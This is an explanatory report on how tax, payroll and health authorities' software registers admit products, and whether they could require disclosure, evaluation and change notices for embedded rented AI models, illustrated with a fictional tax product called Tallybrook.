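# Approved software registers as a means of governing embedded AI models

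## What is an approved software register?

An approved software register is a list of software products or suppliers that have met a public authority's conditions. The authority keeps the list itself or has another body keep it. Tax authorities list programs that file returns, payroll administrators list programs that report wages, and health bodies list software for use in care. The schemes have names such as recognition, certification, accreditation and authorisation, and some of them do not amount to approval. HMRC, the UK tax authority, publishes lists of "recognised" tax software, but its January 2026 *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you’re a software developer* state that HMRC does not endorse or approve any developer or product.

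Approved software registers were developed for software that follows fixed rules. Much listed software now contains AI models, and the vendor (the company that sells the software and answers to the authority) often rents those models from someone else. Whether an authority could use its register to learn about these models depends first on what registers do now.

### Why authorities keep lists

Almost 90 per cent of digital tax returns in the UK pass through software that the tax authority, HMRC, did not write, according to its *Strategic approach to third party software* (2026). Over a decade the number of vendors working with HMRC rose from around 600 to almost 3,000, and in value added tax (VAT) alone from 100 to over 1,000. A tax authority that relies on outside software wants to keep malformed and insecure submissions out of its systems. It also wants the software to be accurate, since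 one mistake in a popular product can affect thousands of returns. Listing a product does not change who is legally responsible for the return. *Setting standards for tax software* (Dodwell, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that the taxpayer answers for the return's accuracy and declares it complete and correct, even though many users experience the software as a black box.

Other registers exist mainly to inform buyers. In January 2026 NHS England opened a register of AI note-taking tools, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced 19 suppliers. By 8 October 2026 the *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30, with a reminder that local NHS organisations are responsible for all assurance and decision-making. A supplier would lose some credibility with hospitals if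 it were delisted, meaning removed from the register, whereas a delisted tax vendor can lose the connection through which its customers file.

### Four ways of admitting software

Schemes differ in what they examine, who examines it, what triggers a new examination, and what sanction follows a failure. They may examine the data connection, the product itself, the organisation behind it, or how that organisation develops and updates its software. This choice matters a great deal for AI, because an examiner who checks only the data connection sees the software's output but not how the software produced it.

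Recognition is usually the lightest arrangement. The authority checks that a product can exchange data with its systems. HMRC, for example, reviews the results of set test submissions but does not examine the product in detail.

Under self-certification, a register admits a product on the basis of the vendor's own declaration and documents, without independent testing. For example, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) requires a signed declaration, evidence of benefit in the NHS, proof of registration as a class 1 medical device, and a video of up to three minutes for each capability. Officials check that the file is complete, give feedback on the videos and aim to finish within two weeks. Spain also uses self-certification for invoicing software, but the declaration covers a specific version. In a specimen declaration from the Agencia Tributaria,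 the Spanish tax agency, the producer states that the system "in the version indicated" complies with the law.

Under third-party certification, an outside body checks the vendor's software for the authority. France has used this for cash-register software, to stop traders from altering or deleting sales records. An accredited body certifies that the software meets four legal conditions, covering the inalterability, security, retention and archiving of data. Until February 2025 vendors could attest to this themselves, but Parliament then made the outside certificate compulsory. In *Report de la mise en oeuvre de la certification des logiciels*, a written question to the government, National Assembly member Molac objected to the cost, putting it at €20,000 for a first certificate and €5,000 to €7,000 a year for renewal, with only two bodies accredited to issue one. Molac was arguing for a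 delay and so had an interest in the figures, but the government did not dispute them. It replied that certifiers set their own prices and that any organisation could seek accreditation.

The compulsory certificate lasted about a year. Article 125 of the finance law for 2026 restored self-certification as an alternative, according to Fiscal Solutions in *Do the French Finance Law 2026 Amendments Bring Self-Attestation as a Possibility*. Gonnu (2026), in *Rétablissement de l'« auto-attestation » pour les logiciels de caisse*, welcomed the change as a relief for makers of free software. Requiring independent testing of AI models as a condition of listing could meet similar resistance. Small vendors objected to paying for checks on four fairly stable properties of a cash register, and a rented model can change more often than those properties do.

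Premarket authorisation is the most demanding of the four. A regulator examines evidence about the product before anyone may sell it, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for many medical devices, including software.

| Scheme and example | Object of examination | Examiner | Trigger for a new examination | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition: UK tax software | Data connection | The tax authority | Mainly complaints; no constant monitoring | Loss of recognition and of access to the authority's systems |
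| Self-certification: NHS note-taking tools | Documents about product and supplier | The vendor, with an official check for completeness | New capabilities, or a further review by NHS England | No penalty in the published notice; buyers may look elsewhere |
| Third-party certification: French cash registers | Four properties of the product | An accredited body | Each new version | Fine on the business that uses non-compliant software |
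| Premarket authorisation: US medical devices | Evidence on the product's safety and effectiveness | The regulator | Significant changes to the device | No lawful sale |

The French trigger comes from inspections, where a trader must produce a certificate or attestation for the version in use. The vendor therefore has to renew the document with every new version, as UNEC's *Fin des logiciels de caisse auto-certifiés* (2025) told the hairdressers UNEC represents. The French fine of €7,500 for each non-compliant program falls on the hairdresser, not the software company. Delisting can also harm the software's users. Dodwell and colleagues warned that the harm could be serious if HMRC cut off a vendor close to a filing deadline, though they knew of no case in which HMRC had cut one off.

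### Software with a rented model inside

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which companies build many different products. An embedded model is a foundation model that works as one part of a larger software product. The company that trains or hosts the model is the model provider. NHS note-taking tools are one example of products with embedded models. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the latest of these tools run on generative AI and large language models (foundation models that produce text).

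The vendor's software normally reaches a rented model through an application programming interface (API), which Dodwell and colleagues define as a set of rules and protocols that lets different applications communicate. They give the example of a weather app, which requests data from a remote server and displays what comes back. Similarly, the vendor's software combines instructions from the vendor with some material from the user and sends this request over the internet to the model provider's computers. The model runs there, so the vendor doesn't need a copy of it. The software receives the model's answer and passes it to the next step.

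Each request specifies which model should answer it. A vendor can request a dated version, called a snapshot, or use a general name that lets the model provider switch the underlying model. A tax product built this way has two external connections, one to the tax authority and one to the model provider, and recognition covers only the first.

The same request can also produce different answers. A language model builds its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one at random according to those probabilities. The vendor can often turn the randomness down to zero, so that the system always picks the most probable token. Even then, the answer is usually not repeatable, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to the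 number of other customers using the server.

Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gives 0.1. A model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. The server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of those additions. A busier server can therefore produce slightly different probabilities for the same request. If two tokens were almost equally likely, the model may choose the other one, and the rest of the output may differ too.

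The effect is easy to see in long answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a summary of the Thinking Machines work by the software company Morph, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. Calculation routines whose results do not depend on batch size made all the outputs match, and Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34 per cent. But those routines run on the server, so a vendor that rents its model cannot install them. A one-word label is less likely to vary than a page of prose, although a borderline case could still receive different labels on different runs.

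A probabilistic component is a part of the software whose output is a statistical estimate or may differ between runs on the same input. A model that always gives the same estimate for the same input is still not a fixed rule, and it can repeat the same wrong answer.

### Three things a register could demand

The authority could require the vendor to disclose that the product contains an embedded model, which model it is, who provides it and what job it does. It could also require evaluation results showing how well the model does that job inside that product, for instance the share of invoices it sorts correctly in a stated set of test cases. Finally, it could require the vendor to report when it changes the model or its instructions, or when it learns that the model provider has made a similar change.

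The demands depend on one another. A test score is of little use if nobody knows which model earned it. It also becomes out of date when the model changes, and the authority will not know of the change without a notice. An official who has only the disclosure knows the model's name but cannot judge whether it suits the task.

Pieces of all three already exist, some as conditions of entry and some only as proposals. NHS England requires applicants to its register to submit a document covering "model accuracy and control, boundaries and bias", and to keep their evidence current. Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry* quotes NHS England's chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, as intending to go beyond existing standards with criteria specific to AI and large language models. The evidence still comes from the suppliers themselves. For tax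 software, Dodwell and colleagues recommended that HMRC consider standards on notifying the use of AI, for example in decisions on tax treatment, and on version numbers and major updates. They did not recommend requiring test scores for a model.

### A fictional product: Tallybrook

Tallybrook, a fictional tax and payroll product for small businesses, is on its country's register of tax software. Its vendor wrote the tax calculations as fixed rules and rents a foundation model for two tasks that involve messy language.

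The model's first job is to classify receipts. When a user photographs a restaurant bill, Tallybrook extracts the text and sends it to the model provider with a list of permitted categories, such as staff travel, client entertainment and private spending. The model returns one category, and Tallybrook then applies its fixed rules. The second job is to classify pay queries. If an employee writes, "I was off sick for three days and my pay looks short," the model classifies the message as a question about sick pay, and Tallybrook opens the matching calculation, which is also a fixed rule.

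Suppose the invented country taxes profit at 20 per cent and allows a deduction for staff travel but not for client entertainment. A £500 bill labelled "staff travel" lowers taxable profit by £500 and the tax by £100. The same bill labelled "client entertainment" does not lower the tax. One of the two returns is wrong because it mislabels the bill, even though the arithmetic in both is correct.

A conventional admission test would be unlikely to detect this. A good example of such a test is in the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS)'s *Assurance Testing System (ATS) Guidelines for Modernized e-File (MeF) Individual Tax Returns* (2025). The test scenarios for the 2025 tax year are six ordinary individual returns, four for non-residents, one for self-employed residents of certain US territories and one request for extra time to file. Each scenario supplies the information needed to prepare the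 forms. The vendor's software computes the return and transmits it, and the IRS system checks the file first against the required format and then against its business rules. The vendor may try as often as it likes until no errors remain. It needs a new software identification number for each tax year, but it is responsible for testing any form it adds after passing.

To pass a test of this kind, Tallybrook would need fixed rules that compute the correct tax, put each figure in the correct box and produce a file that the authority's system can read. But the figures in a set scenario have already been through the bookkeeping. The test includes no photographed receipts and no employee complaints about sick pay, so the vendor could pass with the rented model switched off. The test also would not show whether a borderline receipt gets the same category twice, or whether the model changed between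 January and March.

The IRS acknowledges that its tests "do not contain every possible condition" and leaves vendors to test further cases themselves. The narrow test can fairly be defended on the grounds that people misfile receipts too, and no tax register has ever examined the bookkeeping of the people who type in the figures. Dodwell and colleagues found that the most common error was counting a purchase twice, once from the bank feed and once from the invoice, and that misclassification for VAT was another problem. Tallybrook's errors would be of a similar kind, but they would come from the listed product, and a single change to the rented model could alter the treatment of the same sort of receipt for every customer at once.

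## How do tax and payroll authorities admit software, and what do they ask about AI?

By June 2025 more than 2,500 software products could exchange data with HMRC's systems, according to Dodwell and colleagues. HMRC listed about 1,100 of them publicly, and the rest included several hundred programs that businesses had built to file their own VAT returns. HMRC's published questions to vendors cover many topics, including encryption and advertising, but not AI. Separate HMRC guidance sets out expectations for generative AI, but vendors can join the list without showing that they meet them. Australia's tax office asks harder questions about security but has no heading for AI either. Another Australian department forbids AI in the services it funds unless the department has approved the particular use.

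### How a product becomes "HMRC recognised"

HMRC accepts data by two routes. Software sends personal and company tax returns as XML, a text format that labels every item of data, and sends VAT returns and the new quarterly income tax reports through APIs. Dodwell and colleagues compare an XML return to an envelope that HMRC opens on arrival, and an API exchange to a telephone call, because data can flow both ways. The steps for getting software recognised are similar for both routes, but only vendors that use the APIs have to accept HMRC's terms of use.

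A vendor first registers with HMRC, which gives it credentials for a test service. For XML products, HMRC's *Basic guide for XML software developers* describes two layers of checks. A schema sets the format, structure and types of data that HMRC accepts. Business rules then compare fields and could, for example, reject a return whose total did not match its parts. The test service returns a pass or a fail.

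The vendor applies for recognition once its own tests succeed. HMRC's support team for software developers supplies test scenarios. The vendor's software submits them to the test service, and the vendor sends the resulting files to the team for review. HMRC aims to finish within 10 working days. Officials may ask for a demonstration but do not require a copy of the product. For payroll, HMRC's *Software developers* guidance provides separate sets of 2026–27 test data for PAYE tax (the income tax that employers deduct from wages), National Insurance and student loans.

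HMRC controls the tax calculation especially tightly. Dodwell and colleagues report that software for Self Assessment, the UK's personal tax return, must use HMRC's own tax calculator, even in the few cases where the calculator may be wrong. A UK version of Tallybrook would therefore have very little freedom in computing the tax, though it could decide almost freely whether a restaurant bill counts as staff travel.

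Vendors complain that the test service is a poor guide even to how ordinary software will behave. BASDA, a trade association for business software companies, raised this in February 2026 at HMRC's *Strategic Software Forum* (2026), where officials and large vendors discuss policy. According to the minutes, BASDA reported that the service does not update its records when a vendor submits data, that test values are often unrealistic, and that differences from the live system cause repeated breakages and delays. HMRC agreed to explore improvements. It would have a good deal to build before it could offer vendors realistic receipts, since it cannot yet offer them a realistic set of tax records.

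A vendor that uses the APIs must also answer the questions in HMRC's *Terms of use* before its product can connect to live systems. The vendor names a responsible individual and explains how customers can report a security risk. It also states whether it encrypts customer data, whether the software has passed penetration testing (a deliberate attempt to break in), and, for some taxes, whether the software sends data that helps HMRC detect fraud. HMRC staff review the answers and keep them private.

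None of the questions is about AI. Between September 2025 and June 2026, HMRC added to its *Terms of use* a 72-hour limit for reporting data breaches to HMRC and a warning that it may reject further requests from vendors that persistently break the terms. It published its expectations for generative AI in January, but by June it had not turned any of them into a question.

HMRC comes close to asking about AI models when it asks vendors where their servers that process customer information are. It tells vendors of cloud software to check with their cloud provider. Tallybrook sends the text of receipts to its model provider's computers, so a careful vendor might include those computers in its answer. HMRC would then learn where the computers are, but not which model runs on them or what the model does.

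HMRC states that the terms are "not a legal relationship" with the vendor, but it can withdraw access to its APIs from a vendor that breaks them. Dodwell and colleagues found no formal agreement covering recognition for the XML services, which predate the terms, and recommended extending the terms to XML products. Unless HMRC does so, a new AI question in the terms would not cover the software that files most personal and company tax returns.

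A product that completes the process can join the public list. Its vendor may advertise it as "HMRC recognised" but not as "accredited" or "approved". HMRC says it cannot recommend one product over another and is not responsible for any problems with the products. The payroll list has only two columns, for supplier names and products. One supplier is called AI Payroll, but a buyer cannot tell from the list whether its product contains an AI model.

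Readers easily confuse recognition with approval. Loc (2026), in *One third of tax software unable to file full returns*, described 128 products on an HMRC list as "approved" while reporting that 44 of them could not yet file a complete return for landlords. A column on AI in the list could similarly lead buyers to mistake the vendor's disclosure for HMRC's endorsement of the model.

After HMRC lists a product, its support team checks that the vendor makes the yearly updates for tax changes. HMRC does not otherwise monitor products constantly, and relies on users, competitors and professional bodies to raise concerns. It told Dodwell and colleagues that this makes it confident of hearing about serious violations promptly. That is plausible for a misleading advertisement or a return that fails to go through, because somebody notices. It is less convincing for a model that starts to label private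 spending as a business cost, because the customer pays less tax and has no reason to complain.

### The proposal to notify HMRC of AI

Dodwell and colleagues wrote their July 2025 paper for the Tax Law Review Committee, a group of tax specialists at Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies. The committee authorised publication but does not necessarily share the paper's views. Bill Dodwell is a non-executive director of HMRC.

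The paper's main recommendation is that HMRC should set common core standards for all filing software and check compliance itself, rather than "simply accept assurances from software providers". The standards could require vendors to give a version number and to notify HMRC of major updates and any use of AI, whether to analyse data or to decide tax treatment. A similar notice would cover specialist software that supplies figures for part of a return, such as tax relief on equipment.

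Part of the reasoning is that people cannot guard against something they do not know about. Dodwell and colleagues accept that AI could be helpful overall, provided that HMRC and taxpayers know about it and can consider safeguards. They make this point about specialist tools that prepare figures without connecting to HMRC, but it also applies to Tallybrook. HMRC receives the final figures from a listed product, with no indication that a model sorted the receipts behind them.

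Dodwell and colleagues also worry about users without a tax background. These users should be able to check the figures they typed in, but they are much less likely than a tax professional reviewing the finished return to spot a mistake in what the software did with those figures. Dodwell and colleagues therefore ask HMRC to take account of its responsibility to individuals and very small businesses when it decides how strict the standards and monitoring should be.

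When HMRC decides on penalties, it considers whether the taxpayer took reasonable care. The paper also recommends that HMRC explain how this applies when software caused all or part of an error, and keep that explanation under review as AI develops. A record of AI use could help, because a taxpayer who ignored a clear warning that a model had chosen the category is in a weaker position than one who did not know a model was involved.

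The proposal does not specify how much AI use a vendor would have to report. Dodwell and colleagues suggest that AI could prompt users about similar or identical amounts so that they don't count a purchase twice. A vendor using AI only for these prompts and a vendor using it to decide whether an expense is deductible would both answer yes if asked only whether their product uses AI. HMRC would learn less from that answer as more products include some AI. A description of what the model does would be more useful, as the paper's own examples suggest.

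The suggested version number has a similar limitation. It identifies the vendor's product, but the model provider can replace the model inside that product without the number changing. HMRC would also need to know which model snapshot the product uses.

### HMRC's expectations for generative AI

HMRC set out its expectations for commercial products that help customers with their taxes on 28 January 2026, six months after the paper. The expectations cover transparency, reliable sources, human oversight, data security and ethics. HMRC makes the vendor responsible for ensuring that "any AI model you use" in building the software has strong controls. The wording makes no exception for another company's model.

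HMRC wants vendors to tell users that the product contains generative AI and to make them aware of possible bias and of hallucinations, which are plausible statements that the model has made up. Users should be able to identify the source data, understand how the software processes it, and raise problems with the results. The model should draw on material such as legislation, established case law and official publications. Where needed, the software should prompt users to check results and let them correct errors. It should also flag complicated tax questions and suggest further investigation or professional advice.

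Tallybrook's vendor could follow much of this guidance fairly easily. The screen could show that a model had suggested "staff travel" for the £500 restaurant bill, display the original receipt, and offer a button to change the category. A user who looked carefully would catch the mistake, but someone sorting 200 receipts the night before a deadline probably would not check each one that closely. The guidance does not require anyone to measure how often users do.

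HMRC itself would learn nothing from any of these steps. Vendors must be open with their users, and HMRC expects them to keep up with changes in tax law and to have strong testing, continuous monitoring and version control of "the underlying code and all relevant data sources". But it does not ask them to name the model or its provider, share test results or report a change of model.

Some of the expectations would also be hard to enforce against a vendor that rents its model. HMRC expects vendors to use diverse and representative training data, yet the model provider chose that data, perhaps years earlier, and the vendor may not know what it contained. HMRC also expects vendors to make sure all outputs fully comply with legal requirements, but no vendor can honestly promise that every answer from a probabilistic component will be right. A notice to users or a correction button would be much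 easier to turn into a condition of listing, because an official could check whether it exists.

The guidance covers only generative AI. It would not apply if a rival of Tallybrook sorted receipts with an older kind of statistical model that picks one of ten categories and cannot write text, even though that model's mistakes would have the same effect on a tax return. A rule for any probabilistic component that affects how much tax someone pays would cover both products.

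HMRC says it "expects" all of this but attaches no penalty. Some of it repeats duties that already bind vendors under data protection law. The rest is guidance, whereas HMRC can enforce the terms of use by withdrawing access.

### The plan for stronger standards

HMRC originally intended to publish voluntary standards for tax software by April 2026. Vendors worried about how much detail such standards would need and how they would later become compulsory, so HMRC dropped the idea, according to the February forum minutes. In March it published a plan for writing the standards instead. In *Strengthening standards for software that integrates with HMRC*, HMRC (2026) named five themes:

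- product integrity, which includes testing calculations against current law and customers' particular inputs before release
- supporting correct outcomes, for instance with prompts and warnings when a user enters data
- data accountability, meaning that vendors keep transaction records and audit trails and can give HMRC access to relevant data where a check requires it
- error management, under which vendors detect errors that affect compliance, report significant problems to HMRC and fix them promptly
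- misuse and fraud prevention, including design features that make large-scale abuse harder

The themes include neither AI nor notification of new versions. Still, HMRC could fit much of what it might want to know about embedded models under them. Tests on customers' particular inputs could include photographed receipts. An audit trail of "system events" could record that a model chose a category, and which snapshot of the model was used. If Tallybrook's vendor discovered that its model had been misfiling restaurant bills since March, that could count as a significant problem to report. HMRC has not announced that it will interpret the themes this way.

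HMRC deals with AI more directly in its *Strategic approach to third party software*, published on the same day. It says it will explore what accuracy, transparency, accountability and user protection should mean for AI features, and what safeguards those features may need. It will then consider whether to give vendors more guidance or set further expectations. It also plans to look at stronger testing before release and, where appropriate, monitoring afterwards. The document creates no new obligations.

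The same strategy gives reason to doubt that the standards will cover much of a product's internal workings. HMRC intends to focus on the components that interact with its systems and does not seek to direct the rest of a vendor's development work. Tallybrook's receipt model exchanges data with the model provider and never contacts HMRC. On a narrow reading, the model falls outside HMRC's focus, although it affects the accuracy that HMRC wants to improve. Vendors raised a related problem in February, when they asked HMRC to define "software" and gave AI-assisted functions as an example of a hard case.

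HMRC's indicative timetable runs to late 2027. HMRC planned to draft detailed standards with vendors and others between April and autumn 2026, then test them with vendors until early 2027. From mid-2027 it expects to evaluate the results, align the standards with its terms of use and registration process, and confirm a transition period. A binding AI condition introduced by this route is therefore unlikely before late 2027, and the transition period could delay it further. However, HMRC reserves the right to clarify or apply expectations earlier if needed to prevent harm.

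As of early December 2026, HMRC does not appear to have published draft standards or further forum minutes. At the April meeting, recorded in HMRC's *Strategic Software Forum* (2026), vendors supported the general direction and suggested first running a pilot in a single tax, such as PAYE. PAYE would be manageable because the law fixes most of the deductions from a given wage, so officials can calculate the correct answer in advance. For the same reason, HMRC might learn little from a payroll pilot about models that interpret receipts or employees' questions.

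HMRC's terms of use are the only document it has published that now sets enforceable conditions of access. The March plan introduces no enforceable requirements. The UK government's *Clause 1* (2026) explains that draft legislation would update HMRC's separate power to inspect software during a tax check.

### The Australian tax office's security framework

At the April forum, some vendors pointed HMRC to Australia as a possible model. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) requires vendors to meet its Operational Security Framework before their products can use its digital services. The framework covers tax, accounting, payroll and superannuation (workplace pension) software, whether it connects directly or through an intermediary. It also covers products that one company makes and another sells under its own name, and it may cover commercial software that someone has modified significantly.

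The ATO sets stricter requirements for riskier products. It considers whether the vendor or the customer controls the product, how sensitive the ATO services it uses are, and whether the product holds more than 10,000 client records. Tallybrook would fall into the top of five categories if its vendor hosted it for 50,000 Australian businesses and it used a high-risk service.

The vendor registers, tests its product in the ATO's test environment, and completes a security questionnaire at the same time. The ATO asks for evidence under 12 headings, including audit logging, encryption, data hosting, personnel security, supply chain and third-party add-ons. None of the headings in the January 2026 version was AI. A vendor that meets the requirements receives a letter of confirmation, and the ATO lists its commercial products on a public register.

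Of the ATO's requirements, certification goes furthest beyond HMRC's process. *Further guidance on requirements* describes two ways of meeting it. A vendor can obtain independent certification against a recognised security standard, which involves a yearly audit by a qualified assessor, or it can assess itself against one of several standards and explain how it applies each control. The ATO does not expect every vendor to comply with every control, but a vendor that falls short must either explain the gap or say how and when it will close it.

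The vendor must also show every year that its products still comply. If it assessed itself, it reviews the assessment annually and submits an updated one every two years. If a significant change in its environment affects the controls described in the assessment, it must send a revised version as soon as possible.

The ATO is a working example of a tax authority that requires vendors to report changes, but the reporting trigger is about security. Suppose Tallybrook moves to a new snapshot from the same model provider, and the new model labels more restaurant bills as staff travel. Its encryption, logins and data storage stay the same, so the vendor would probably have nothing to report. If it moved to a different provider with servers in another country, the hosting arrangements might change and the ATO might hear about it. Even then, the ATO would learn about how the data is stored, and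 the effect on tax returns would remain unexamined.

The hosting requirement is nevertheless a useful precedent for questions about rented models, because it covers a supplier that the vendor does not own. Vendors must already tell the ATO the name, location and security certification of the company that hosts their data. By default they should keep the data in Australia. A vendor that wants to store it abroad must consult the ATO and assess several risks, including the risk that the hosting company fails to perform as agreed. The ATO could similarly ask vendors to name their model provider, although they would find it harder to obtain information about the model's training or accuracy.

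### The employment department's stricter rule

By contrast, the September 2025 framework of Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations bars AI in the delivery of the department's services unless the department has approved each use. The rule applies no matter who built the model, and organisations must report changes.

Approving each use separately avoids the difficulty with a simple yes-or-no question about AI. The rule also covers uses of rented models. For example, if an employment service rented a language model to summarise interviews with jobseekers and later wanted it to recommend training courses, the new use would need its own approval, even though the model and its provider were the same. The department can then treat a drafting aid differently from a tool that influences someone's options.

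The department can insist on this more easily than a tax authority can, because it pays organisations to deliver employment services and can make its rules a condition of that work. HMRC does not buy the software on its lists, and it depends on that software to receive most returns. It also works with almost 3,000 vendors. If each had only two AI features, approval by use would mean nearly 6,000 applications, not counting those for later changes. A tax authority could reduce the number by requiring approval only where a model affects the amount of tax or pay, and a simple notice for the rest.

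### Filing and payroll schemes in other countries

The US, Canada and Germany test software before relying on the data it sends. The IRS runs its scenario tests for each tax year, and the Canada Revenue Agency certifies products every year for NETFILE, its online service for personal tax returns.

In Germany, employers must send their social insurance reports from a payroll program, or an electronic form-filling tool, that has passed a system examination by ITSG, a technical body of the statutory health insurers. A German payroll vendor therefore has a much stronger reason to cooperate than a vendor seeking a voluntary badge, since employers could not use its program for their reports without a pass. If the authorities wanted to ask about embedded models, they could use the existing examination, and every vendor would have to answer.

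Tests that compare deductions with set answers would still miss errors in how Tallybrook handles pay queries. An employee who writes that their pay "looks short" may be asking about sick pay, unpaid overtime or a change of tax code, and the program could calculate all three correctly but misunderstand which one the employee means.

The British, Australian and American schemes differ most in how often the authority returns to a product it has already admitted:

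| Scheme | What the authority tests | How often | What it asks about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC recognition | Set test submissions; for API products, also answers on security, data handling and marketing | At entry, then mainly yearly tax updates and complaints | Nothing in the terms of use; separate guidance on generative AI |
| ATO security framework | Evidence under 12 security headings | Every year, and after a significant change affecting security controls | No AI heading in the January 2026 version |
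| Australian employment department's AI framework | Each proposed use of AI in service delivery | Before use, with later changes reported | Approval for every use, whoever built the model |
| IRS e-file testing | Returns prepared from set scenarios | Every tax year | Nothing in the test scenarios |

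## What do health regulators ask about models inside medical and clinical software?

Health regulators can demand far more evidence about a model than tax authorities do, but mainly when the software that contains it is legally a medical device. In the US, the manufacturer of an AI device usually has to satisfy the FDA before selling it, although the public sees only part of the evidence. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with generative AI. Hospitals and GP practices in England already use generative AI to write up consultations. A tool that only does this is not a medical device under UK guidance from July 2026, and the register of suppliers relies on their own evidence.

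### How the FDA authorises software

The FDA has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress excluded from that definition software for running a health facility, keeping patient records, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, and storing or displaying certain data. Congress also excluded some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A hospital could therefore use the same rented model to schedule appointments and to interpret chest X-rays, and the FDA would have authority only over the X-ray use.

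The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from low risk (class I) to high risk (class III). Most AI devices so far are in class II and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. To do this, it compares the two products' intended use, technology and performance in tests. The maker of a new program that flags possible strokes on brain scans could, for instance, compare it with an older program that does the same job. A novel device of low or moderate risk can go through the "de novo" procedure, while a class III device needs premarket approval, supported by clinical evidence.

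In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers describe in their applications how the model works, how they developed and tested it, and which data they used. Two trade associations for device makers objected that the draft concentrated on complex AI and did not address simpler systems, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*. The recommendations do not bind manufacturers, but a company that ignored them would risk difficult questions from reviewers.

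A full application along these lines would cover disclosure and evaluation results, two of the three things a register could demand. The FDA also learns of many changes, because it generally requires a further submission when a manufacturer alters an authorised device. Changes can be exempt from this requirement if the manufacturer described them in advance in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises along with the device.

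### What the public can read about a device

After authorising a device, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence. Researchers have repeatedly found that these summaries lack detail. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public documents for 130 AI devices. For 59 devices, the documents did not give the sample size of the evaluation, and for 93 they did not report testing at more than one site. A buyer would want to know both the sample size and the number of sites, because a model can do well at the hospital where its developers tested it and worse at another with different scanners or patients.

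Information about training was just as patchy in a larger and more recent review. Lin and colleagues' *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered 691 devices and found that 53 per cent of the summaries omitted the size of the training sample and more than 95 per cent gave no demographic information.

The FDA may have seen the facts that these figures count as missing when it authorised the devices. It warns on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain. A hospital deciding whether to buy a device cannot tell whether the manufacturer never supplied a figure or the FDA received it but did not publish it.

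The same page hosts the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which had about 1,450 entries in June 2026. The list links each device to its database entry, but the FDA says it is incomplete. The agency finds devices mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms and checking how it has classified them, so a product whose summary does not mention AI may never appear. The list can also be out of date. Lenz (2025) noted in *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* that the FDA had not updated it between September 2024 and July 2025. When MedTech Dive downloaded the list on 11 May 2026, the latest update was from 4 March.

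With its July 2025 update, the FDA also announced a plan to explore ways of tagging devices that contain foundation models, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. The tags would help clinicians and patients recognise when a device uses a large language model. They were still only planned in November 2025, and the FDA does not appear to have introduced them since. Meanwhile, the agency encourages manufacturers to include the relevant information in their public summaries.

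Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* shows how hard it is to identify devices that use foundation models when they are not tagged. The consultancy found two products explicitly described as using a foundation model, both made by the radiology company Aidoc and cleared in early 2026. Four more had descriptions of a related design that didn't use the phrase. For another eight, Innolitics had to infer the use of a foundation model from press releases, research papers or the breadth of tasks the device could perform. It argues that manufacturers describe new designs as "deep learning", an established term, because this makes it easier to show substantial equivalence to an older device.

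If that is right, voluntary disclosure in the summaries will miss the products the tag is meant to identify. A mandatory question on the application form would work better, because the FDA could define the term and every manufacturer would have to answer.

A box marked "generative AI" would need a careful definition so that manufacturers knew which reading applied. Singh, Bapna, Diab and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found more than 100 devices that use AI to generate data, but none that involved a large language model. The FDA's definition of generative AI covers models that produce synthetic images as well as text, so a broad reading might include some devices that the agency does not count as generative.

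### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Some generative products are moving towards authorisation. The FDA has given several of them breakthrough designation, which offers priority attention during development and review but does not permit sale. They include a tool for patients from RecovryAI and products that draft radiology reports from chest X-rays. Many companies prefer to avoid FDA regulation for now, for instance by selling administrative tools. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who works on device regulation, told MedTech Dive.

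On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI devices. According to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not specify what evidence the agency will expect. The paper also takes no position on whether the FDA would need new legal powers. It contains 26 questions, and comments were due by 19 October.

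*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) centres on a grid for judging risk. One axis describes what the software does and has four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting autonomously. The other axis describes how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer, from limited to severe.

An app for people with heart disease gives information if it tells a patient that their risk of a heart attack in the next ten years is 12 per cent. It directs an action if it tells them to go to an emergency department now. It goes further if it orders a blood test for a doctor to approve, and further still if it orders the test without anyone's approval. The underlying model could be the same in all four cases.

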